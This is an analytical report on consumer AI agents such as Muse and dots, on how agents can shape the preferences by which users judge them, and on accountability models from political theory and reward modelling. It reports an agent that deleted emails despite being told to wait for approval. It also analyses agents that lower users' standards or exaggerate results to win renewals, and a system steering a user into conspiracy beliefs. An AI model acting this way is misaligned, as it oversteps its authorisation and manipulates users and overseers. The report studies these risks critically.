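# Preference formation and accountability for AI agents acting on a user's behalf

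## The agent, the user and the problem of judging the agent's work

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to take actions towards a goal. People use agents to buy goods, book travel, write messages and negotiate bills. They usually judge an agent's work by whether its user, the person it acts for, is satisfied. But the agent also asks the questions, picks the options and frames the results, so it can help form the preferences by which the user judges it.

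A chatbot runs on the same kind of model as an agent but only produces text. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a chatbot as returning its answer and waiting for the next prompt, while an agent calls external tools, queries databases, keeps information from one task to the next and works through many steps with little human involvement. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the actions. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help word a reply, whereas an agent can in theory read the message, work out a likely answer and send it. Designers choose how much supervision an agent has, so some agents pause for approval before each action and others run whole workflows unsupervised.

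Lawyers and economists used the word "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf before it was applied to software. In this report, "human agent" means a person in that role, and "agent" alone means the software.

### What consumer agents do in late 2026

Meta released an agent called Muse to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also stores details the user mentioned only once and makes unprompted suggestions, for instance by turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list. It checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, 2026).

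OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots, and on 13 November gave a limited group of American subscribers a payment function for them. The Polish news round-up *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) explains that the user confirms the products, the amount and the card before every transaction, and that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits, product categories or time windows within which the agent buys more independently. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that dots "learn what matters to you". In one example, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

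Most people still do less with agents than the launch announcements suggest. In March 2026, *Agentic AI and consumers*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that most consumer AI had so far worked as a tool, leaving coordination, monitoring and action to the user. In September, TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (2026) still called purchases by agents rare and said shoppers mainly used agents to research products, then decided for themselves. This limits the harm a mistaken purchase can do, but it does less to limit an agent's influence on what people want, because some options drop out during the research and never reach the user.

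### A household and the parties around it

In a hypothetical household of two adults, one is the user, who gives an agent two jobs: to keep the home stocked with groceries, cleaning products and small appliances, and to keep it on a suitable electricity tariff. The other adult pays half the bills and never talks to the agent.

The jobs are realistic. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, reports that Muse found a cheaper plan from the same internet provider and then asked whether to phone the company's retention team. In an online survey of 1,000 adults commissioned by the German energy supplier E WIE EINFACH in autumn 2026, 64% could imagine letting AI search for and compare electricity tariffs, and 35% could imagine leaving the whole switch to it. An energy supplier has an interest in such answers, and what people will do may differ from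 what they can imagine doing.

The provider of the household's agent is the company that develops it or offers it to users. Sometimes one company, the developer, trains the underlying model and another, the deployer, turns it into a product. A sponsor is a business that pays for a place among the agent's suggestions, such as an energy supplier that pays commission on each new contract. The platform is the shop, marketplace or comparison site on which the agent acts, and the user's consent does not bind it. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that in September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse from its shop and told customers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted.

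Amazon also holds several of these positions at once. It runs a shop, sells advertising and, since May 2026, has offered its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

Finally, an affected third party is anyone who bears the effects of the agent's action but did not instruct the agent. In the household, this is primarily the second adult, who will pay half of whatever tariff the agent and the user choose.

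### Stated, considered and constructed preferences

Economists study delegation through principal-agent theory, in which the principal is the person who delegates, here the user. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory and the law of agency to AI agents, and identifies problems of information (the agent has facts the user lacks), discretion and loyalty. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents.

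Standard principal-agent models assume that the principal already wants something definite and that the task is to get the agent to pursue it. That assumption often fails in the household. The user's stated preference, meaning what she says when asked or when giving an instruction, may be "a cheap tariff". Her considered preference is what she would still endorse after learning the relevant facts, including how the preference came about. She might learn that the cheap tariff carries an exit fee, or that she came to focus on price because the agent's first question was about price. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, since it depends on what she would think under conditions that may never arise, so one can only gather evidence about it.

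For many choices, people also have no settled preference to report. Psychologists who study decisions have long argued that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. Most people know whether they like coffee, but few have a ready view on how many euros a year they would pay for a guaranteed electricity price. When someone asks, they build an answer from the wording of the question, the options on display and whatever comes to mind. This process of coming to want something is preference formation. An agent's influence on it is preference shaping, whether or not the influence is intended or good for the user. Elicitation means finding out a user's preferences through questions, examples or past choices, though a question can also shape the preferences it elicits.

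An agent can influence a user's choice by changing what she believes, changing what she wants, or helping her find out what she wants. Suppose the household's user leaned towards a variable tariff but chose a fixed one. The agent may have told her that the variable rate rose twice last year. This would change her belief but not her aim of a low bill over the year, and anyone could check the claim against the supplier's records. Or the agent may have presented price certainty month after month as the mark of a well-run home, until she began to care about certainty for its own sake. This would change what she wants, and a fact-checker might find no false statement in the conversation. Or the agent may have helped her find out what she wants by asking how she felt when last winter's bill jumped, which led her to realise that the surprise had bothered her more than the amount.

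All of these conversations end with a click on the same tariff, so the purchase record cannot be used to tell them apart. Even a full transcript may not be enough, because if the user had no view about certainty beforehand, the question about last winter may have created the view it seemed to uncover.

### Accountability, authorisation, oversight and contestability

The word "accountability" is often used loosely, sometimes as little more than praise for good conduct. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it narrowly for the study of European institutions. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum may question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. The forum is whoever is entitled to demand the explanation, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. *An Interactionist View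 of Accountability* still divides the relationship into these three stages.

This definition requires more than transparency. Muse, for instance, gives its user what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. For Bovens, this kind of transparency gives a forum information but does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Someone must be entitled to question the record, and the actor is only providing information unless consequences are possible. Those consequences need not be legal penalties; bad publicity counts, and so does a forum's power to block a decision.

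Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind as the actors to be held accountable. Software can generate an explanation of a purchase, but it cannot pay a fine or be hurt by bad publicity. For most purposes, the accountable actor must therefore be the provider, which has to explain the agent's behaviour.

The forum that judges an agent's work need not be the principal. Courts judge officials who do not work for them, and professional associations judge their members. This matters for AI agents because a user whose standards the agent has shaped is poorly placed to be the only judge. Regulators are one alternative. The CMA notes that on 30 October 2026 it and the other members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (the financial, data protection and communications regulators) published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

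Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Authorisation comes earlier and is the user's grant of power to act, with its scope, limits, duration and means of withdrawal. The household's user might authorise grocery orders up to a weekly sum but no change of tariff without her consent. Oversight is the supervision of the agent while it works, including the ability to step in. It often relies on checkpoints, where the agent must stop until a person or a rule allows it to continue. Dots come with built-in rules about when to ask for approval, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026). But an agent may not obey an instruction to wait. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her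 approval, and the agent deleted emails anyway.

Contestability is the practical ability of a user or other affected person to challenge an action and have it reviewed and corrected. Accountability can exist without it. For example, a regulator might fine the household's provider for misleading tariff advice while the household stays locked into the contract.

### Why approval is weaker evidence than it seems

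The central problem is that, in ordinary use, an agent may help form the standard by which its user judges its work. The household's user asks the agent, in a short instruction, to choose a tariff. The agent asks her a few questions, searches the market, discards most of what it finds and presents two or three offers with a recommendation. She approves one. The provider, and probably the user too, then counts her approval as evidence that the agent served her well. But if the agent's questions and framing helped form her standard, she might have approved a worse tariff just as readily.

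A calculation with invented figures shows how much a user's approval can lose its value as evidence when the agent influences her standards. Suppose half of an agent's recommendations fit the user's considered preferences and half do not. If her standards are independent, she approves 90% of the good recommendations and 30% of the poor ones, so her approval raises the probability that a recommendation is good from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the agent's framing shifts her standards towards whatever it recommends, and she approves 95% of the good recommendations and 85% of the poor ones. Her approval then raises the probability only to about 53%. Because her overall approval rate has risen from 60% to 90%, the agent appears to have improved when measured by user satisfaction.

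Approvals can also become grounds for giving an agent more power. Jack Forestell, an executive at the card network Visa, said that moving from recommendations to purchases "requires a whole different level of trust", which in his view comes from the underlying infrastructure, security and rules (Fortune, 2026). In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* (2026), he said this leads to a point where the user has approved a thousand purchases and the agent asks whether it should stop checking. Those approvals are strong evidence that the payments work, but much weaker evidence that the purchases suited the user if the same influence lies behind every approval, because the approvals are then not independent judgements.

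The user's approval is still useful for judging the agent's work when she can compare the result with something the agent did not supply. She will notice shoes in the wrong size, a late delivery or a bill higher than last year's. Shop assistants and human advisers also shape preferences, and their customers are often glad of it. The household's agent differs from them because it can handle every stage of the choice, over months, and remember earlier answers, while the user may never see the offers it rejected.

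The work of setting up or judging such an arrangement has a natural order. The first step is to choose a kind of accountability, because that determines who may demand an explanation and on what grounds. Theories of political representation offer several models. The second step is to decide which changes in a user's preferences are acceptable, which provides a standard to test the agent against. The third is to question the user in wording that does not steer the answers, and to test whether the agent is following the user or leading them. The user also needs separate safeguards against the interests of the provider and its sponsors, possibly including a duty of loyalty, which is a legal or professional duty to put the user's interests first. After that, one can use the law of agency as a starting point for writing an authorisation, arrange oversight of the agent at work, and give users and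 other affected people a way to contest what it did.

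## Choosing what kind of accountability to rely on

Political theorists have described several ways to control people who act on behalf of others. Citizens can judge a representative by results and dismiss a poor one. They can look for someone who would act well even when nobody is watching. They can also decide beforehand whether a representative should follow instructions or use independent judgement. A household with an AI agent has the same options. However, all of them assume that the people being represented have their own standards, and an agent that shapes those people's preferences undermines that assumption.

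Fearon's definition in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012, first printed in 1999) fits both settings. One party is accountable to another if there is an understanding that the first must act on the second's behalf, and if the second can reward or punish the first for its conduct. Fearon puts more weight on the power to punish than Bovens, whose definition gives more weight to explanation.

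### Dismissing the agent for poor results

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) presents one of the first formal models of control by dismissal. Voters in the model ignore campaign promises, because a politician has no reason to keep them once elected. They consider only how well they fared during the term. The officeholder first learns how favourable circumstances are (θ) and then chooses how much effort to make (*a*). Voters see only the product *a*θ, which is their welfare. They re-elect the officeholder if it reaches a cutoff *K*, and otherwise elect a rival with the same abilities and motives.

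The officeholder never puts in more effort than the cutoff requires, which is *K*/θ. With a cutoff of 6, the officeholder needs 3 units of effort when θ is 2 and 12 units when θ is 0.5. If further terms in office aren't worth 12 units of effort, the officeholder makes none. Voters therefore do worse if they set the cutoff so high that officeholders give up, or so low that officeholders can meet it with little effort.

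The household's user has the same difficulty. She sees the electricity bill but not how carefully the agent searched, and the bill also depends on wholesale prices. The strength of her threat to leave depends on her alternatives. In Ferejohn's model, challengers matter only because they are available to take over. If switching agents means losing months of stored details about the household, her threat is weaker.

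Ferejohn also found that an officeholder can escape control when voters judge by their own separate interests, because the officeholder can play one group off against another. Voters regain control if they agree on a single overall measure of performance. The household's two adults could do this by judging the agent on the total yearly cost of running the home. Without such an agreement, an agent that pleases the user at the other adult's expense will keep its role.

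Ferejohn concluded that voters should hold the cutoff constant. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, found an error in the derivation and showed that voters usually do better by becoming more lenient over time. Politicians put in more effort now because the prospect of later leniency makes office more valuable. In a simple case, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, and a defeated politician never returns. The chance of re-election then starts at 50% and climbs towards about 68%. A user who grows more lenient towards her agent may therefore be acting sensibly, and her leniency alone does not show that the agent has manipulated her.

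More importantly here, both versions of the model assume that the officeholder's performance cannot change the cutoffs voters will apply later. Gieczewski and Li point out that this is why an officeholder gains nothing by exceeding the current cutoff. But an agent that talks to its user every day can change her later cutoffs, even without performing better.

### A rating that the agent can move

Suppose a user renews her agent each year if she rates its service 7 or more out of 10, and she now rates it 6. The agent could raise her rating to 7 by improving the service, such as by finding her a cheaper tariff, or by lowering her standard, such as by repeatedly telling her how much more other households pay. She renews in both cases, and the provider's records look the same.

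The agent's choice of route will depend on how much effort each one takes. Let *x* be the improvement in service and *y* the fall in the user's standard, both in rating points. The agent needs *x* + *y* = 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that improving the service takes 4*x*² units of effort and lowering the standard takes *y*². Improvement alone would take 4 units. The mix that takes the least effort improves the service by 0.2 points and lowers the standard by 0.8 points through persuasion, for a total of 0.8 units.

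Being stricter does not help the user much. If she raises her threshold to 8, the gap doubles, and the easiest mix for the agent becomes 0.4 points of improvement and 1.6 points of persuasion. Of the extra point she demanded, 0.2 comes from better service and 0.8 from changing her mind.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A provider that tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most renewals will favour whichever version raises ratings most easily. If that version exaggerates its results, for instance by comparing every bill with the most expensive tariff on the market, the provider may never learn why it did well.

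A lower standard can also be a better one. The user may have given a 6 because she expected the cheapest tariff in the country every month, which no fixed contract can deliver. An agent that explains this lowers her standard by telling her something true and useful. If her rating rises while an outside measure, such as her yearly cost compared with the cheapest similar offer, stays flat, her standard has probably changed. This doesn't show whether the change was good, a question that formal models of changing preferences address directly.

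### Choosing an agent that is already well disposed

Fearon doubts that elections work mainly through punishment. Voters often believe that they can barely observe what politicians do or tell whether it serves the public, so they have little basis for punishing them. The threat of punishment is also less credible once candidates differ in quality, because a sensible voter will then pick whoever will probably do best, even if that person has just had a poor term. A user who thinks her agent is still the best on offer will likewise keep it after a bad year, and the provider can foresee this.

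The alternative is to put the effort into choosing the agent. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) argues that citizens can do relatively little monitoring if they find a representative who already wants what they want and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. This works best when the representative faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly. These conditions describe a household agent fairly well.

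A reputation that consists of other users' ratings and renewals has the same defect as the single user's rating of 7. The user needs evidence from people whose standards the agent has had no chance to shape, such as independent testers.

A tester can run copies of the same agent in a thousand invented households, vary one detail at a time and see whether the recommendations follow the household's needs or the sponsor's commission, which nobody can do with a candidate for parliament. But a politician's character usually lasts longer than a software version. After a user has chosen an agent, the provider can change its underlying model, instructions or advertising arrangements, so she, or a tester acting for her, has to repeat the selection after every major change.

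Mansbridge keeps accountability in this model but changes its form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that a well-chosen representative mainly has to explain the reasons for each decision. In narrative accountability, the explanation goes only from the representative to constituents, as in the published opinions of the US Supreme Court. In deliberative accountability, representatives and constituents ask and answer questions to find out whether they still agree.

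Deliberation is the more demanding form of accountability between people, and normally the preferable one. It is riskier with an agent that shapes preferences, because a conversation about whether the agent still serves the user well gives the agent another chance to influence her answer. A written explanation that the second adult or an outside reviewer can read later is less open to this influence, because the agent cannot adjust it to the reader's reactions.

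### Following instructions or using judgement

A principal also has to decide whether the representative should be a delegate, who follows the expressed wishes of the people represented, or a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is best for them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices judgement to their opinion betrays them.

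Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) still shapes the debate, thought both sides were partly right. In her view, a representative must act in the interest of the people they represent and may act independently, but those people must be capable of judging for themselves and must not object to what the representative does in their name. Persistent conflict between the two is a sign that something has gone wrong.

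An agent that shapes preferences can satisfy the condition about objections without serving the user. She does not object to the fixed tariff, because months of conversation have taught her to like fixed tariffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pitkin's distinction between symbolic representation, judged by how far the represented accept the representative, and substantive representation, judged by whether the results serve their interests. Satisfaction scores measure acceptance, but providers tend to present them as evidence that the agent serves users' interests.

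Making the agent a strict delegate does not solve the problem. The instruction "find a cheap tariff" may result from the agent's first question, so the agent can follow the instruction exactly and still have helped to form it. If the agent is instead a trustee, acting on its own judgment, the user can no longer check its actions against an instruction.

Splitting the choice into parts makes some of this easier. Andrew Rehfeld (2009), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how responsive they are to sanctions. The household could tell its agent to aim at the good of both adults, rely on the user's judgement about what matters, and calculate for itself what each tariff would cost.

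### What language models do as trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested the two roles on four now-old language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. In the delegate condition, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, the model estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no".

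The trustee estimates took two forms. In one, the model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added the scores, with an adjustable discount for later periods. In the other, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score. The option with the higher total became the trustee's vote. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without a biography, and called this the model's default.

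The trustees' votes on contested policies, such as the minimum wage or immigration, moved towards the model's default when the researchers weighted long-term interests heavily.

| Share of votes matching the model's default, contested policies | Delegate | Trustee, long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
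| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. The change was greatest for profiles whose predicted views differed most from the default, so the people a trustee overrules most are those who disagree with the model.

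Fulay and colleagues also tested policies on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and limits on carbon emissions. The trustees mostly moved towards the expert view, with support for limiting emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%. The researchers present this as a benefit to weigh against the bias on contested questions. But every model's default already matched the expert view on these policies, so the experiment cannot separate better reasoning from a simple return to the default, which counts as bias on the contested questions.

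The biographies were also artificial, and no real person judged whether the trustee's vote served them. The experiment still points to a risk for the household. How much to pay for a guaranteed price is a matter of taste, and experts don't agree on an answer. If a trustee agent falls back on its model's default in such cases, it will steer many different households towards the same choice, and each user may mistake that choice for advice about her own situation.

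### Representatives who change the views they represent

Long before AI agents, political scientists noticed that representatives may gain by changing the preferences of the people who judge their work. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) contrasts promissory representation, in which voters judge politicians by the promises they made in the last campaign, with anticipatory representation, in which politicians try to please the voters of the next election.

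These kinds of accountability differ in timing. A politician who faces reelection in four years has to guess what voters will want by then. Those preferences are still forming, so the politician can influence them in the meantime. If a new tax is unpopular, persuading constituents to like it can protect the politician's seat as well as voting against it would. An AI agent that comes up for renewal every year can likewise either do what its user wants or influence what its user wants.

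Mansbridge does not treat all such influence as wrong. She distinguishes education, which uses arguments on the merits and serves voters' interests, from manipulation, which misleads voters or works against their interests. This distinction is useful but hard to apply to the household, because it depends on the user's interest. For the tariff, that interest is the user's considered preference, which nobody can observe directly.

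Partly for this reason, Mansbridge argues that we should judge anticipatory representation by the quality of the whole system and not only by the relation between one representative and one voter. A politician who misleads voters has opponents who want to expose the deception and journalists who may report it. The household's agent, by contrast, talks to its user in private, so no rival agent hears the conversation, and nobody has an interest in correcting what the agent says.

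Good field evidence shows that politicians can change their constituents' views. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with American state legislators to randomize the content of official letters to constituents. Some people learned the legislator's position on an issue with reasons, and others with little justification. Many constituents adopted the legislator's position even without much argument, and those who had previously disagreed did not think worse of the legislator for it.

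*Follow the Leader?* (Lenz, 2012) used surveys that interviewed the same people several times. Voters mostly chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's policy views. They were much less likely to switch to a politician who shared the views they already had. But they did change their support in response to performance, especially the state of the economy.

These findings do not show how strongly an agent influences its user. Legislators have the authority of their office and the loyalty of their party's voters, while an agent interacts with its user far more often and knows more about them. But the contrast Lenz found suggests that people defend their standards better where they can observe results for themselves. The household's user is probably a better judge of whether the bill went down than of whether she should care about price certainty.

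Some theorists go further and hold that representation always helps to create what it represents. Michael Saward describes representation as a claim in which a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a real referent. In the household example, the provider (the maker) presents its agent (the subject) to the user (the audience) as standing for a family that values predictable bills (the object). The object is a simplified and selective portrait of the actual household (the referent). If the user accepts this portrait, she may start to act like the family in it, and her later choices will then seem to confirm that it was accurate.

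According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Fossen replies that a represented group can exist before anyone represents it and still change through being represented. This seems true of the household, which had a budget, a need for heating and a dislike of unpleasant surprises before the agent arrived. A reviewer can compare the portrait with these.

Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, accepts that people's preferences depend on context and that representatives help to form them. She argues that researchers alarmed by this should reconsider what they expect of democracy. On her account, representation is legitimate if it is reflexive, meaning that the system as a whole gives people ways to object to and revise how others represent them. Applied to an AI agent, this suggests asking whether the user can notice the agent's influence,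 hear another view and reverse the result, since it is unrealistic to demand that the agent have no influence. Philip Pettit's theory of non-domination, which concerns power that people cannot check, suggests a similar standard.

### What carries over from politicians to software

Kolt argues that even without preference shaping, the usual means of control fit AI agents poorly. Incentives work on people because people want money, status or freedom, which software does not want by default. A developer could build an agent that cares about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to remove. In many cases, incentives also address the wrong failure. They can motivate a disloyal human agent, but a bonus would not help an AI agent that lacks the competence to read an unfamiliar contract correctly.

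Monitoring is also limited because agents can act faster than people can follow, and some of the decisions people delegate to them are hard for anyone to evaluate. Using one AI system to monitor another would help with speed, but Kolt warns that the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent. Enforcement is also much less effective, because penalties do not deter software and shutting an agent down may be expensive once people depend on it.

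*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, adds that it is unclear whose agent the software is, because several parties steer the same system. One company trains the model, another may host it and write its standing instructions, a third may add tools and further instructions, and the user makes her request last. A developer's safety instructions override the user's when they conflict, so the system's loyalty is divided from the start.

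Giving the user complete control would be a poor remedy, since an agent with undivided loyalty would also help her commit fraud. *Agents Aren’t Agents* also rejects treating the software as a junior agent working under the provider, because the software has no assets and cannot bear liability. The remaining option is to treat the provider as the legal agent and make it fully responsible for what the software does.

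The best reply to Kolt's argument about deterrence is that providers care about money and reputation. Kolt notes that other legal scholars expect AI producers to be highly sensitive to reputational damage. A provider can also correct a fault in every copy of an agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

Moving the sanction to the provider does not make the user's rating reliable, though. If the only sanction is that dissatisfied users cancel, the provider has a reason to raise satisfaction in the easiest way available, and the problem in the renewal example recurs at the company level. The threat of cancellation may even lead the provider to build an agent that lowers users' standards. A sanction helps against preference shaping only if someone other than the user sets the standard for applying it.

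Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) listed seven ways to hold international organisations to account when the people they affect cannot vote them out. One is market accountability, which depends on customers' choices and therefore on preferences the agent may have shaped. Legal accountability, through courts, and peer accountability, through evaluation by similar organisations, depend much less on those preferences. Reputational accountability falls in between, because the provider's critics may be its users or independent investigators.

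Providers can also weaken legal sanctions. *Agents Aren’t Agents* lists some of the ways: writing terms of service that narrow their duties, discarding logs, and splitting products among so many companies that nobody can prove who caused the harm. A provider may also ask the user to approve an action after the agent has taken it, and later attribute the harm to her decision. Her approval, which is already weak evidence of good service, then also helps protect the provider from liability.

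*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) suggests another reason to look beyond satisfaction. It treats the use of AI by public authorities as a principal-agent problem with three weak points: people may be unable to assess how the system decides, the authority may become too dependent on the system to take the task back, and there may be no effective way to contest a decision.

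The researchers ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The researchers randomly varied whether each description showed people doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and one of the three weak points.

When the text mentioned only benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 for the human version, but people's sense of losing control was also 0.36 points higher. When the text added a weak point, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to between 5.36 and 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

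Wuttke and colleagues call the wider pattern "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency hide a loss of control that people resent once they notice it. Their experiment shows that people can trust an arrangement more and feel less in control of it at the same time. A provider that asks its users only how satisfied they are would not find out whether they feel less in control. The experiment measured reactions to short texts about government, so it cannot show that users of a shopping agent lose control or would mind if they did.

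### Matching the form to the task

An agent that shapes preferences can undermine any form of accountability, but each form fails in different situations, so a user can choose among them for each task. The choice depends mainly on how far she already has a standard that does not come from the agent.

| Task in the household | What to rely on | Who judges, and by what standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering goods the household already buys | A delegate role, with dismissal for poor results | The user, by her own list and price limit |
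| Calculating which tariff costs least | Selection of a tested agent, which may use its own judgement in the calculation | An independent tester, by yearly cost at the same consumption |
| Deciding what a guaranteed price is worth | The user's own decision, after hearing from a source other than the agent | Both adults, by reasons they can state without the agent |
| Keeping sponsors' payments out of the advice | Sanctions on the provider | A regulator or court, by published rules |

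For groceries, it works well enough for the user to judge the agent by its results and dismiss it if they are poor. She knows what she ordered, sees the results every week, and a mistake does little harm. The tariff calculation is harder for her to check, but a tester can check it for everyone. The agent has the most room to shape how much she wants price certainty, and neither its obedience nor its good judgement protects her much from that.

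Mansbridge recommends relying mainly on selection and secondarily on sanctions, since real arrangements always mix the two. For an AI agent, that priority seems right only if independent tests exist and someone repeats them after updates. Otherwise, the household should give the agent less discretion and rely on narrow instructions and results that household members can measure themselves.

The user can also make her threat to dismiss the agent more reliable. Before the agent starts work, she and the other adult can write down what would make them stop using it, such as a yearly cost more than 5% above the cheapest comparable offer. Voters in Ferejohn's model cannot bind themselves to a future decision, and writing the standard down does not bind the household either. But it preserves a standard from before the agent had any influence, so the two adults will at least have to notice if they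 later relax it.

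## Deciding which changes in a user's preferences are acceptable

The household's two adults can use a standard written down beforehand to see whether they have relaxed it, but not whether they were right to. An agent cannot avoid all influence on the user, and some influence does the user good, so someone has to decide which changes in the user's preferences to allow.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence them, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. But an agent that never takes a position can still influence users, because it has to choose which tariffs to show first.

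### The same user before and after

Suppose the household's user can choose between plan A, a variable tariff, and plan B, a fixed one. At first she values A at 10 and B at 6 (these figures are invented). After months of conversation about price certainty, she values A at 4 and B at 12. She picks A if the agent leaves her preferences alone and B if it shapes them.

By her original preferences, the shaping left her 4 points worse off, with a plan worth 6 instead of 10, but by her later preferences it left her 8 points better off, with a plan worth 12 instead of 4. If the agent may shape her preferences only when both her original and later selves would agree to it, her original self's objection rules it out. A satisfaction survey would not record that objection, because she would answer it after her preferences had changed.

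This seems to favour asking the first self or requiring both selves to agree, but either rule can forbid changes that most people would call learning. Suppose another user values an evening music lesson at 3 and an evening of television at 5. After a year of lessons, she would value a lesson at 9 and television still at 5. Her first self prefers television, so both rules forbid the agent to steer her towards lessons, even though it is hard to appreciate music fully before learning some.

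The agent could tell her that people who take lessons usually come to love them. If this raises her own estimate from 3 to 6, she will choose the lessons, and the agent will have changed only a belief. If she doesn't care what she would come to love, the rule still forbids the lessons. The same argument could help sell the fixed tariff, since it may be equally true that people who sign up for one come to value it.

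In the tariff case, the shaping raised her figure from 10 to 12, but this is a gain only if both selves use the same scale. Months of enthusiastic conversation may only have made her express herself more strongly, in which case her later figures should be halved to 2 for A and 6 for B. She would still prefer B by three to one, but the change from 10 to 6 would look like a loss. Asking each self to compare the two plans avoids this problem, because each then uses only her own scale.

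### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the user wants and stays fixed.

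Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change. They add a set of "cognitive states", each written θ (unrelated to the θ in Ferejohn's model). A cognitive state covers everything that affects how the user evaluates a step, including her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function, *R*θ. An action can change both the world and θ, so the same step can receive different scores depending on which θ is used to judge it.

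In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes the theories, he scores doing nothing at −100 and more theories at 100. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step. Over two steps, showing him theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so by this measure the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

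Carroll and colleagues apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who would condemn the system in Bob's case would approve of it in Diana's. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can give a different answer for each.

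A designer must nevertheless choose which θ will score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this.

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's own at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please later |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
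| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her preferences improve further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still permits quick manipulation |
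| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

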